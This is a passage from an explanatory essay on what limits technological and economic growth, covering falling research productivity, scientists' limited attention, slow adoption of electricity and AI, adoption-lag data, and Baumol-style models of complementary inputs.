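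Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, or growth of about 35% a year. They treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers over the same period and found that the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold. Since 18 times as many researchers produced the same growth rate, research productivity had fallen 18-fold, the figure Thorstad cites, or by 6.8% a year.

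The size of the fall depends on whose research spending counts. It is eightfold if each firm's research is weighted by its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold on a broader measure. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352-fold, but mostly because the companies were once so small. In 1971 Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

The 18-fold fall was in the percentage gain per researcher, while the absolute gain rose. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three-million-fold, so each effective researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

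The same figures imply that θ is roughly 0.8 for chips, if the 18-fold rise in researchers was just enough to offset the three-million-fold rise in A. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while research productivity fell 41-fold. If total factor productivity grew by around 1.5% a year over that time, θ would be about −2.5. Growth in the whole economy would then be far harder to accelerate than growth in chips, because hyperbolic growth would require the feedback from better technology to more researchers (η in the earlier model) to be above 3.5 rather than 0.2. The estimate for the economy is less reliable, partly because the measure of research spending includes music, books and films.

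The table gives some of their other results. "Research effort" is the effective number of researchers, except for cancer and heart disease, where it is the number of publications or clinical trials.

| Area | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall |
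| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold fall |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold fall |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise |
| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold fall |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold fall |
| Heart disease, all publications | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold fall |
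| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold fall |

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but the research behind them grew much faster. Cotton is an exception if the research includes crop protection. Yields are a narrow measure of farming, but an OECD chapter reports that broader measures of American agricultural technology have slowed too, and that changes in climate and pests do not easily explain the slowdown.

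The medical results are less convincing. Bloom and colleagues measured output by the years of life that falling death rates saved. For cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so the trend depends on the starting date. By 2006 each clinical trial was associated with just over one year of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with more than eight in 1985. But publication counts can overstate the growth in research, because scientists may split the same work into more papers. Data on new drugs avoid this problem because they can be compared with research spending, which is easier to measure. Productivity measured this way fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007 and then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was down fivefold from 1970.

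Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded American companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by an average of about 10% a year. The researchers consider these data weaker than their case studies because companies often go public after a run of success, so their growth may slow afterwards even if ideas are no harder to find.

### Scarcer ideas or longer learning?

These results cannot show whether people are the limit. In Jones's model, a fall in o (fewer easy ideas) and a rise in bs (more harm from specialisation) both lower θ, so either one means that more researchers are needed to sustain the same growth. Jones says that the burden of knowledge could explain why ideas seem to run out, or could add to the slowdown caused by a real shortage.

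His figures suggest that the burden is too small to explain the whole fall in chip research productivity. If teams grow only because people specialise, the 35% rise in team size between 1975 and 1999 means expertise narrowed by about a quarter. At that pace, it would have narrowed by about 40% between 1971 and 2014. For this to explain an 18-fold fall in productivity, researchers would have to lose more than 40% of their output each time their expertise narrowed by 10%, which seems far too much. Longer study adds little, because the age at which inventors first patented rose by only about three years over the same period. This is a rough estimate, since chip designers may have specialised faster than other inventors. But much of the extra effort probably went into problems that were harder in themselves, such as making ever smaller transistors work.

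Other economists deny that ideas have become harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked the patents of all American firms to their research spending. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose from 1977 to 2017. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% gained about 2.6% more patents early in the period and about 4.8% more by the end. Highly cited and breakthrough patents showed similar trends, so an increase in trivial patents does not easily explain the rise. Growth in a firm's patents also remained about as closely linked to growth in its sales per worker, but the part of that growth that patents do not account for declined.

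The study by Fort and colleagues covers many firms that earlier studies missed. Patents per research dollar did fall among listed companies, the pattern that first suggested a decline. But patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, as they acknowledge, and their estimates do not prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents.

Whether they contradict Bloom and colleagues depends on how much an average patent adds to technology. If each one adds a fixed amount, a rising number of patents per researcher only requires θ to be above zero. Bloom and colleagues claim θ is below 1, so both findings can be right, and the estimate of 0.8 for chips fits both. If each patent instead raises technology by a fixed percentage, which is closer to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, the two findings conflict.

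Growth per researcher could also fall for other reasons while ideas stay as easy to find. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, finds that the returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that new products may also have made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. Each company's research can then be profitable even though much of it only replaces what others have just built. Fort and colleagues also mention work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute falling average productivity to people less suited to research moving into it. Bloom and colleagues' method partly allows for this, because weaker researchers earn less and so count for less. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* instead blames markets that have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity, which would be a limit on adoption rather than learning.

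### Attention in crowded fields

Researchers who have reached the frontier of a field still need to give it attention every week to keep up. In his 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon explained that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". More information can therefore leave people no better informed, and organisations have to decide what their members should ignore.

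Simon's starting point hardly needs a test, since nobody can read an unlimited number of pages in a day, but whether readers have already reached their limit is an empirical question. The information scientist Carol Tenopir and her colleagues have surveyed American academics about their reading since 1977. The average rose for decades, then fell from 27 articles a month in 2005 to about 22 in 2012. These are the academics' own estimates, so a small fall may mean little, but the number of published papers kept growing throughout. An immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, cites a roughly 16-fold increase in most disciplines over fifty years.

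It is harder to show that this shortage of attention slows science. The best-known attempt is *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which used 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. They proposed that overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to famous papers they already know. Authors would then tie their work to those papers, and ideas that do not fit would have trouble finding reviewers and readers.

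Chu and Evans also argued that new ideas hinder one another. They compared a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, a single one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far. Similarly, a promising paper may never gain a wide readership if hundreds of others arrive before people have had time to discuss it.

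As expected, citations became more concentrated as electrical engineering grew. When the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share of the less-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%. In very large fields, the most-cited papers kept receiving the same number of citations each year, while those just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year.

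A paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% in its field typically took nine years to do so in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. Papers in large fields thus rarely became famous through readers gradually discovering them and telling others. Chu and Evans also found fewer disruptive papers in large fields, though other researchers dispute how to measure disruption.

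Part of this could be a statistical effect. Chu and Evans found that the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed much less from year to year in large fields, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.25 in small ones. But the top papers in a large field collect many more citations, so chance reorders them less. The nine-year rise to fame is harder to explain this way.

A more serious problem is that large fields also tend to be old. A field may grow because its founders had good ideas, and later researchers would then have good reason to keep citing them. Chu and Evans say they cannot rule this out, although field size still mattered after they controlled for the passage of time. Their best evidence for an attention limit is that the same experienced scholars cited famous papers more often in years when their field published more.

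However, citations measure progress only indirectly. A large field may split into specialties in which new ideas spread quickly, and Chu and Evans had no reliable way to study groups that small. Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault also found, in "The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007" (2009), that citations were spreading across more papers in science as a whole. This does not refute Chu and Evans's result about individual fields, but it does mean that publishing more papers does not always concentrate attention.

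### Future shock

Simon and Chu and Evans were concerned with information, while the journalist Alvin Toffler was concerned with change more broadly. In *Future Shock* (1970), he argued that people who face too much change in too short a time suffer stress and disorientation, and eventually cannot adapt or make sensible decisions. He thought this was already happening in rich countries. If he was right, people can absorb new technology only so fast, even if each new product is easy to use.

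Toffler's main evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who assigned points to events such as a death in the family, a marriage or a house move. Pleasant changes counted too, because people must adapt to them as well. Rahe and his colleagues recorded the recent life changes of about 2,500 American sailors before a voyage and then counted their illnesses at sea. Sailors with more points fell ill more often, but the correlation was about 0.12, so life changes accounted for little more than 1% of the differences in illness.

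Later work weakened the case further. In 1975, Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer found that undesirable events were associated with distress, while desirable ones generally were not. This suggests that people suffer mainly from bad changes, whereas Toffler's argument required change itself to be harmful. None of these studies measured technological change, either. People can lose a spouse while the technology around them stays the same, and they can buy a new phone every year without much trouble.

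Toffler also gave no figure for how much change people can bear, which makes his claim hard to refute. Since 1970, hundreds of millions of people have started using personal computers, the internet and smartphones without the general breakdown he feared. This is evidence against a low limit, but the limit could still be higher. His idea remains a reasonable guess about how people might respond to much faster change, but there is little evidence about where the limit lies.

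### Search engines and AI readers

The natural reply to Simon is that machines can do the reading, and search engines were an early version of this. In "Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship" (2008), James Evans, who later coauthored the study of large fields, found that as more old journals went online, researchers cited fewer different articles, and newer ones. He suggested that people leafing through printed volumes had come across work they weren't looking for, while search took them quickly to whatever others already cited. Larivière and his colleagues, writing partly in reply, found no such narrowing overall.

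Studies of AI are also mixed. In "Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus" (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues, again including Evans, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. If AI lightened the burden of knowledge, we would expect scientists to become leaders earlier. But ambitious or well-funded scientists may also adopt AI sooner, so the tools may not have caused the difference.

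The same study found that AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists working on related questions. It attributes this to scientists moving towards established problems, where data are plentiful and AI works best. Most of the papers studied predate systems that can read and summarise the literature, so the findings apply more to AI used for analysing data than to AI used for reading.

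Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied language models more directly in "Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models", looking for signs of AI-assisted writing in three large collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Scientists posted substantially more papers after they began to use these models. AI-assisted search also led people to more varied earlier work, the opposite of what Evans had found for online journals. But polished writing became a less reliable sign of good research, so readers lost one quick way to decide what to skip.

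In his 1971 essay, Simon wrote that a computer saves an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An AI system that reads a thousand papers and recommends five meets this condition if people can trust its choice without checking the other 995. A system that helps each scientist write twice as many papers does not save attention unless machines also do most of the reading.

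## Limits on how fast organisations and societies adopt new technology

Even if machines took over the reading and the research, people would still have to put the results to use, and inventions can arrive faster than people adopt them. An inventor has to get a new machine working only once, but thousands of firms then have to buy it, train their staff, rearrange their work and find out what it is good for. Each firm repeats much of this effort because firms work in different ways.

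Adoption also varies in depth. A person or firm may have only tried a technology (first use), may rely on it for a large share of the work (intensive use), or may have changed buildings, jobs and routines to suit it (reorganisation). Nearly everyone can try a technology long before it has much effect on output.

A delay between invention and use doesn't necessarily slow a trend. In the earlier example with φ = 2, technology becomes infinite after 50 years. If people always start using inventions 20 years after they appear, the technology in use follows the same curve 20 years late and becomes infinite in year 70. But if researchers also have to wait 20 years for the tools they need, dA/dt depends on the level of A 20 years earlier. If A was 1 until the start, it then reaches only about 2.4 by year 50 and never becomes infinite, though it eventually outgrows any exponential. Slow adoption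 can therefore prevent a singularity if it delays research itself, or if the delay keeps growing because people can absorb only so much at a time.

### Electrifying the factory

The best-known case of slow adoption is the electric motor. In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers seemed to have done little for productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David recounted that factories had been just as slow to benefit from electricity. An article on History News Network dates the first generating stations in New York and London to 1881. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

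A steam-powered factory had a single large engine that drove the machines through long shafts and belts. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the move from this arrangement to electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they used smaller motors to drive groups of machines, and eventually gave each machine its own.

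The first of these changes saved some energy but left the work much as it was. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, because the ceiling no longer had to carry heavy shafts. Devine considers the energy savings less important than the extra output from each worker and each unit of capital. But these gains required new buildings, a new flow of materials and engineers who knew how to design both.

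Owners also had good reason to wait, because a working steam plant could remain profitable for years even if a new electric one would have been better. David found that electrification went faster in growing industries, which were building new factories anyway. This suggests that some of the delay came from the long life of buildings rather than from slow learning. Firms can adopt software without replacing their buildings, so the 40-year delay is a poor forecast for AI. The time engineers and managers took to work out a better factory design is a closer parallel.

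Manufacturing productivity growth finally rose sharply in the 1920s. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the increase. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the surge to a new way of running factories after the First World War, rather than to electricity alone. Wages had risen as immigration fell, so managers had more reason to save labour.

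The timing fits David's account well, but the evidence on cause is weaker. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out that the original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist, so economists have few data on individual factories. Comparisons of whole industries can't easily separate the effect of the motors from the effects of other changes the owners made. Adoption followed an ordinary S-curve. A logistic curve through the electric share of factory power in 1900 (5%) and 1920 (50%) reaches 81% in 1930, and the actual share was 80%. Productivity surged in the second half of that curve, when most of the power was already electric.

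### Reorganisation as a hidden investment

Economists call electricity and computers general purpose technologies because they are used throughout the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why such a technology may at first seem to make firms less productive. When a firm redesigns its processes and trains its staff, it uses labour and equipment that could have produced goods for sale. The knowledge and routines it builds are valuable, but national accounts mostly leave them out. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, falling while firms build these assets and later rising faster than actual productivity, because the assets help produce measured output but are not counted as inputs.

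For a single type of equipment, their equation for the error is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here zI/Y is the share of output that firms spend on the equipment, and λ/z is the total value they create for each dollar of that spending, including hidden assets. The terms g_I and g_K are the growth rates of the investment and of the capital stock. Suppose firms spend 1% of output on AI equipment, and every dollar comes with three dollars of training and redesign, so that λ/z is 4. If investment grows by 40% a year and the capital stock by 20%, measured productivity growth is 0.6 percentage points too low. If investment later grows 10 percentage points more slowly than the stock, measured growth is 0.3 points too high. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

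Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI could already explain slow growth in the United States. Growth in 2010–2017 was 0.55 percentage points a year below its earlier rate, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Firms had spent between $26 billion and $39 billion on AI in 2016, so to explain the shortfall, each dollar would have needed to come with roughly three to four dollars of hidden investment. They thought this plausible, since investors had once valued computer equipment at nearly $12 for each dollar spent. But AI spending had been far smaller a few years before, so it could not explain most of the slowdown. Their 2021 version of the paper also adjusts for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, which puts total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure.

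These estimates infer hidden assets from share prices. A company's shares may also be worth more than its equipment because it has few competitors or because investors are too optimistic, so some of the supposed investment in reorganisation may not exist.

Factory data suggest that the early productivity losses from adopting AI are partly real. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that manufacturers lost productivity when they first deployed AI. They also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which are signs of a costly adjustment. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average. Because this average covers only the survivors, it makes adoption look safer than it was for all the firms that started it.

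The J-curve supports the claim that a technology's benefits are delayed, but not that they are permanently capped. If hidden investment is large, true productivity is growing faster than the statistics show. The delay would become a cap only if new technologies arrived so often that firms had to reorganise again before they had benefited from the last change.

### Have adoption lags shortened?

Whether firms and countries can keep up with more frequent inventions depends partly on how quickly they adopt each one. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries since 1820. The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in their 2010 version. They measured each lag from a technology's invention to the date when a country began using it, not the date when most people had it. They often lacked data on when use began, so they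 inferred the date from the shape of the later growth in use. For example, the first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the growth of the merchant fleet implies adoption in 1813, a lag of 25 years. The method gave plausible and precise results for about two-thirds of the cases.

Newer technologies spread faster. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, a technology invented ten years after another was adopted 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

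Two technologies invented ten years apart came into use in the average country only 5.7 years apart, so the average country was adopting major technologies about 1.75 times as fast as inventors produced them, by catching up on a backlog. This is hard to reconcile with a human limit, fixed over two centuries, on how soon a country can first use a technology. But the catching up has to end, because the lag between invention and first use can't fall below zero. If personal computers, invented in 1973, took 14 years to come into use, the trend would bring the lag to zero for technologies invented in about 2005. After that, countries can adopt new technologies no faster than inventors produce them.

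The newer *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. It fits a percentage decline instead, with lags shrinking by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. At that rate, they halve every 62 years and never reach zero. The table gives some of the results. Intensity is how much countries use a technology once they have adopted it, compared with the average for advanced economies.

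| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
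| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The table shows that a technology can arrive quickly without being used heavily. The internet reached the average country within six years, but countries then used it less than half as much as advanced economies did. The 4G figures are an even weaker guide to use, because they count everyone within range of the network, whether or not they have a phone. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) also finds that technologies do not follow an S-curve when the data include how much each adopter uses them.

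The shortening of lags is probably exaggerated too. Such studies usually include a technology only after many countries have adopted it, so they miss recent inventions that spread slowly. A study done in 1990 might well have left out solar power, which would have made the trend look neater. Solar power's long lag may also have more to do with its price than with people's capacity to absorb it, since early cells were far too expensive for power stations.

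### Shorter cycles and human lifetimes

If growth depends on a series of major innovations, people may need to adopt them at ever shorter intervals. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo, West and colleagues, 2007) derives this from differences between large and small cities. Many features of a city grow in proportion to N^β, where N is its population. For new patents in American cities, β was 1.27, so a city with twice as many people had about 2.4 times as many new patents. Total wages also grew faster than population, while roads and electrical cables grew more slowly.

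Bettencourt and colleagues then assumed that a city spends its resources on supporting its people and adding new ones. If R is the yearly cost of supporting one person, E the cost of adding one, and Y₀ a constant, this gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

Growth levels off when β is below 1. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to start growing, its population would become infinite at a finite date. Resources run out before then, so the city stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new cycle. Each cycle starts with a larger population N, so the time before the population would become infinite gets shorter, in proportion to 1/N^(β−1).

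"Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities" interprets the ratio E/R in its growth equation as the time a person takes to become productive, about 20 years. It calculates that a city of a million people has around 50 years before its predicted size becomes infinite, and needs its next major innovation before then. The paper also notes that innovations now arrive at intervals shorter than a human life. Geoffrey West, one of its co-authors, doubts that people can keep adapting to ever shorter cycles, according to a review of his later book, *Scale*.

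His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the equation. The 20 years affect the length of a cycle but don't set a minimum, and nothing in the equation represents how fast people learn. The timing is also very uncertain. An interval of 50 years corresponds to a β of about 1.1, and the population would then have to grow a thousandfold to halve the interval. If β is 1.2, the same formula gives an interval of only about six years for a city of a million people. The evidence that cycles shrink within a single city comes from New York. Cities can also copy each other's innovations.

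Workers can evidently retrain mid-career, since personal computers spread through offices faster than people retired. Career length is a more plausible limit on changes that require a new profession, or that managers trained in the old methods have to approve. If people learned new methods only at the start of a 40-year career, a new method would take about 20 years to reach half the workforce. If major changes came more often than that, many workers would still be using the methods of two or three changes ago.

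### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI will transform the economy only as fast as people and institutions change, which they expect to take decades, however quickly the models improve. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

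*AI as Normal Technology* separates several stages that forecasts often treat as one. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, a large language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. People who create simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, when habits and institutions change, for example if everyone comes to expect software made just for them. A review on Jotwell gives a legal example in which one company can improve a research tool with a new model, but law firms still have to decide to use it.

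Each stage of adoption has its own delays. A model's high score on a bar exam doesn't show how useful it will be to lawyers, because they spend their days on other work. Developers then have to make a product reliable enough for customers, often by learning from its failures in use. They can't rush this where failures injure people, as the slow spread of self-driving cars shows. A program that many hospitals used to predict sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in an independent study. Even after a product works, organisations have to change jobs, rules and legal responsibilities, as factory owners had to change their buildings.

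Narayanan and Kapoor are right that progress at an early stage doesn't guarantee progress at a later one, so the impressive models released since 2025 are evidence against them only if people also put those models to work quickly. But their forecast that adoption will take decades depends on how similar AI is to earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Her objection is sound, because cars and electric motors could not help their owners reorganise, whereas an AI system can write training material, connect old software to new and take over some tasks without the rest of the firm changing. New companies can also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower ones.

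In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people can now get access to a new AI tool almost instantly. But they argue that diffusion also requires fitting the tool into real work, which still takes time. They say compromise with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass people, is difficult because the two sides disagree about what causes technology to change society, as well as about dates.

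Later that year, the two sides published a joint essay called "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built systems that match people at all mental work, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread within a few years. The limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply as long as organisations need people to fit AI into their work, and the main remaining disagreement is about how long that will last.

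### How deeply people have adopted AI

People have been extremely quick to try AI, so willingness to try a new tool isn't what limits the pace of its effects. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that by July 2025 about 700 million people used it each week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Most of them already had a phone or computer and could start for free.

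Intensive use has lagged behind. ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four per user per day. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with an American survey from August 2024, in which about 40% of adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are old for such a new technology. Counting messages also increasingly understates use, because a single message can now start hours of work by an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps).

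People can also start making fuller use of a technology quickly when developers remove an obstacle. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem before answering, but users had been slow to find and choose them. GPT-5 removed the need to choose by switching to reasoning automatically. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the share of free users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7% within days of GPT-5's release.

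Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to almost 10% in August 2025. The Bureau then asked about AI in any business function, which also covers tasks such as marketing and accounting, and about 18% said yes. Joining the two series would show a sudden jump caused largely by the new wording. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share saying yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

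If that rise continues along an S-curve, half of American firms will use AI in about three and a half years. Electric motors took 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. But this comparison overstates how fast firms are adopting AI, because the survey counts a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a company that has rebuilt its work around AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of plants had used some AI by 2021, before ChatGPT, but the share was far lower when plants were weighted by how intensively they used it.

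Reorganisation is the hardest stage to measure. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit was 37%, no higher than a year earlier. These figures are self-reported, and a company can deploy many agents without changing how it works.

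A J-curve would produce this pattern, since companies pay to reorganise before they benefit, but so would agents that cost as much as they save. If companies are building hidden assets, those that began earliest should be the first to report higher profits over the next few years. If the agents aren't worth their cost, the early starters should do no better than the rest. The American factories are only a partial precedent for early starters profiting first, because their early adopters grew faster on average but did not necessarily earn more.

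## Economic limits: scarce inputs and unequal progress across sectors

Even if every firm reorganised around a new technology at once, total output might rise only modestly. The technology would make some goods and tasks very cheap, while others would need as much land, energy or human work as before. People would spend most of their money and effort on what had not become cheaper, so economic growth would depend mainly on progress in those areas.

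### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, using the performing arts as his example. A Beethoven quartet takes four musicians as long to play today as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers now produce far more per hour, so their wages have risen, and concert halls have had to raise pay too or lose people to other jobs. Tickets have therefore become more expensive relative to goods such as shirts and radios. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects nursing, teaching and childcare.

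Whether unequal progress slows the whole economy depends on what people buy as prices change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) imagines an economy that produces only information and handicrafts, with rapid progress in information and very little in handicrafts. If people buy only slightly more information as it gets cheaper, they spend a growing share of their income on handicrafts, and growth in total consumption falls towards the slow handicraft rate. If they buy so much more information that its share of spending rises, growth climbs towards the fast rate, a case Nordhaus calls "Baumol's cost euphoria".

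He looked for the cost disease in 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. In general, the categories with the fastest-falling prices lost a little of their share of spending, as expected. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose while its prices fell. The overall drag on growth was only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so the disease has been mild so far. It could become more serious if progress became much more uneven.

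### Two inputs that need each other

The same reasoning applies to production. Suppose output Y depends on a fast-improving input A, such as computing, and a slow one B, such as human care:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

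With ρ = −1, σ is ½ and the formula simplifies to Y = 2AB/(A + B). If B stays at 1, output is 1 when A is 1, about 1.8 when A is 10, and stays below 2 however large A becomes. The table shows how much this depends on σ.

| A (with B = 1) | Y if σ = 0.3 | Y if σ = 0.5 | Y if σ = 1 | Y if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
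| Infinite | 1.35 | 2 | infinite | infinite |

Suppose B is fixed, A grows by 35% a year, the pace of Moore's law, and σ is 0.5. Output grows by 15% in the first year, 1.7% in the tenth and less than 0.1% in the twentieth, even though A keeps growing at the same rate. If B instead grows by 1% a year, output growth settles at 1%. With B fixed, even an infinite amount of A would only double output, so hyperbolic growth in A would not help much.

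### Weak links

Michael Kremer, who built the population model described earlier, published another model in 1993 that economists call the O-ring theory. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though its other parts worked. Similarly, a necessary task that improves slowly is a weak link that holds back the output of all the others.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who estimates that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at roughly 2% a year, as it has since 1870. This could mean that computers mattered little for growth, or that growth would have slowed without them.

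In "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. They divided production into tasks and let machines take over more of them each year. This raises machine owners' share of income. But machines also make the output of automated tasks cheaper, which lowers that share if the tasks are complements. The two effects can balance, so an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady, moderate rate. Growth can become explosive in their model if AI takes over every task, in research as well as production.

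In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to quantify this. They had an AI research tool list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and four-fifths in 2023. Machines improved at the tasks they had taken over at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

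They then calculated that if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but given them no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. So growth came mostly from moving more tasks to machines, rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. But this result depends heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If firms really automated at half the estimated pace, the machines' lead over people could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year for business as a whole, compared with 3.6 in the main estimate.

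A simple formula gives the effect of doing some tasks infinitely well while everything else stays the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s and σ both at ½, this gives the doubling in the earlier example. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, infinitely good software would raise GDP by less than 1%, because software accounts for only about 2% of GDP. Work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by about 19%.

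Their simulations of the future add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

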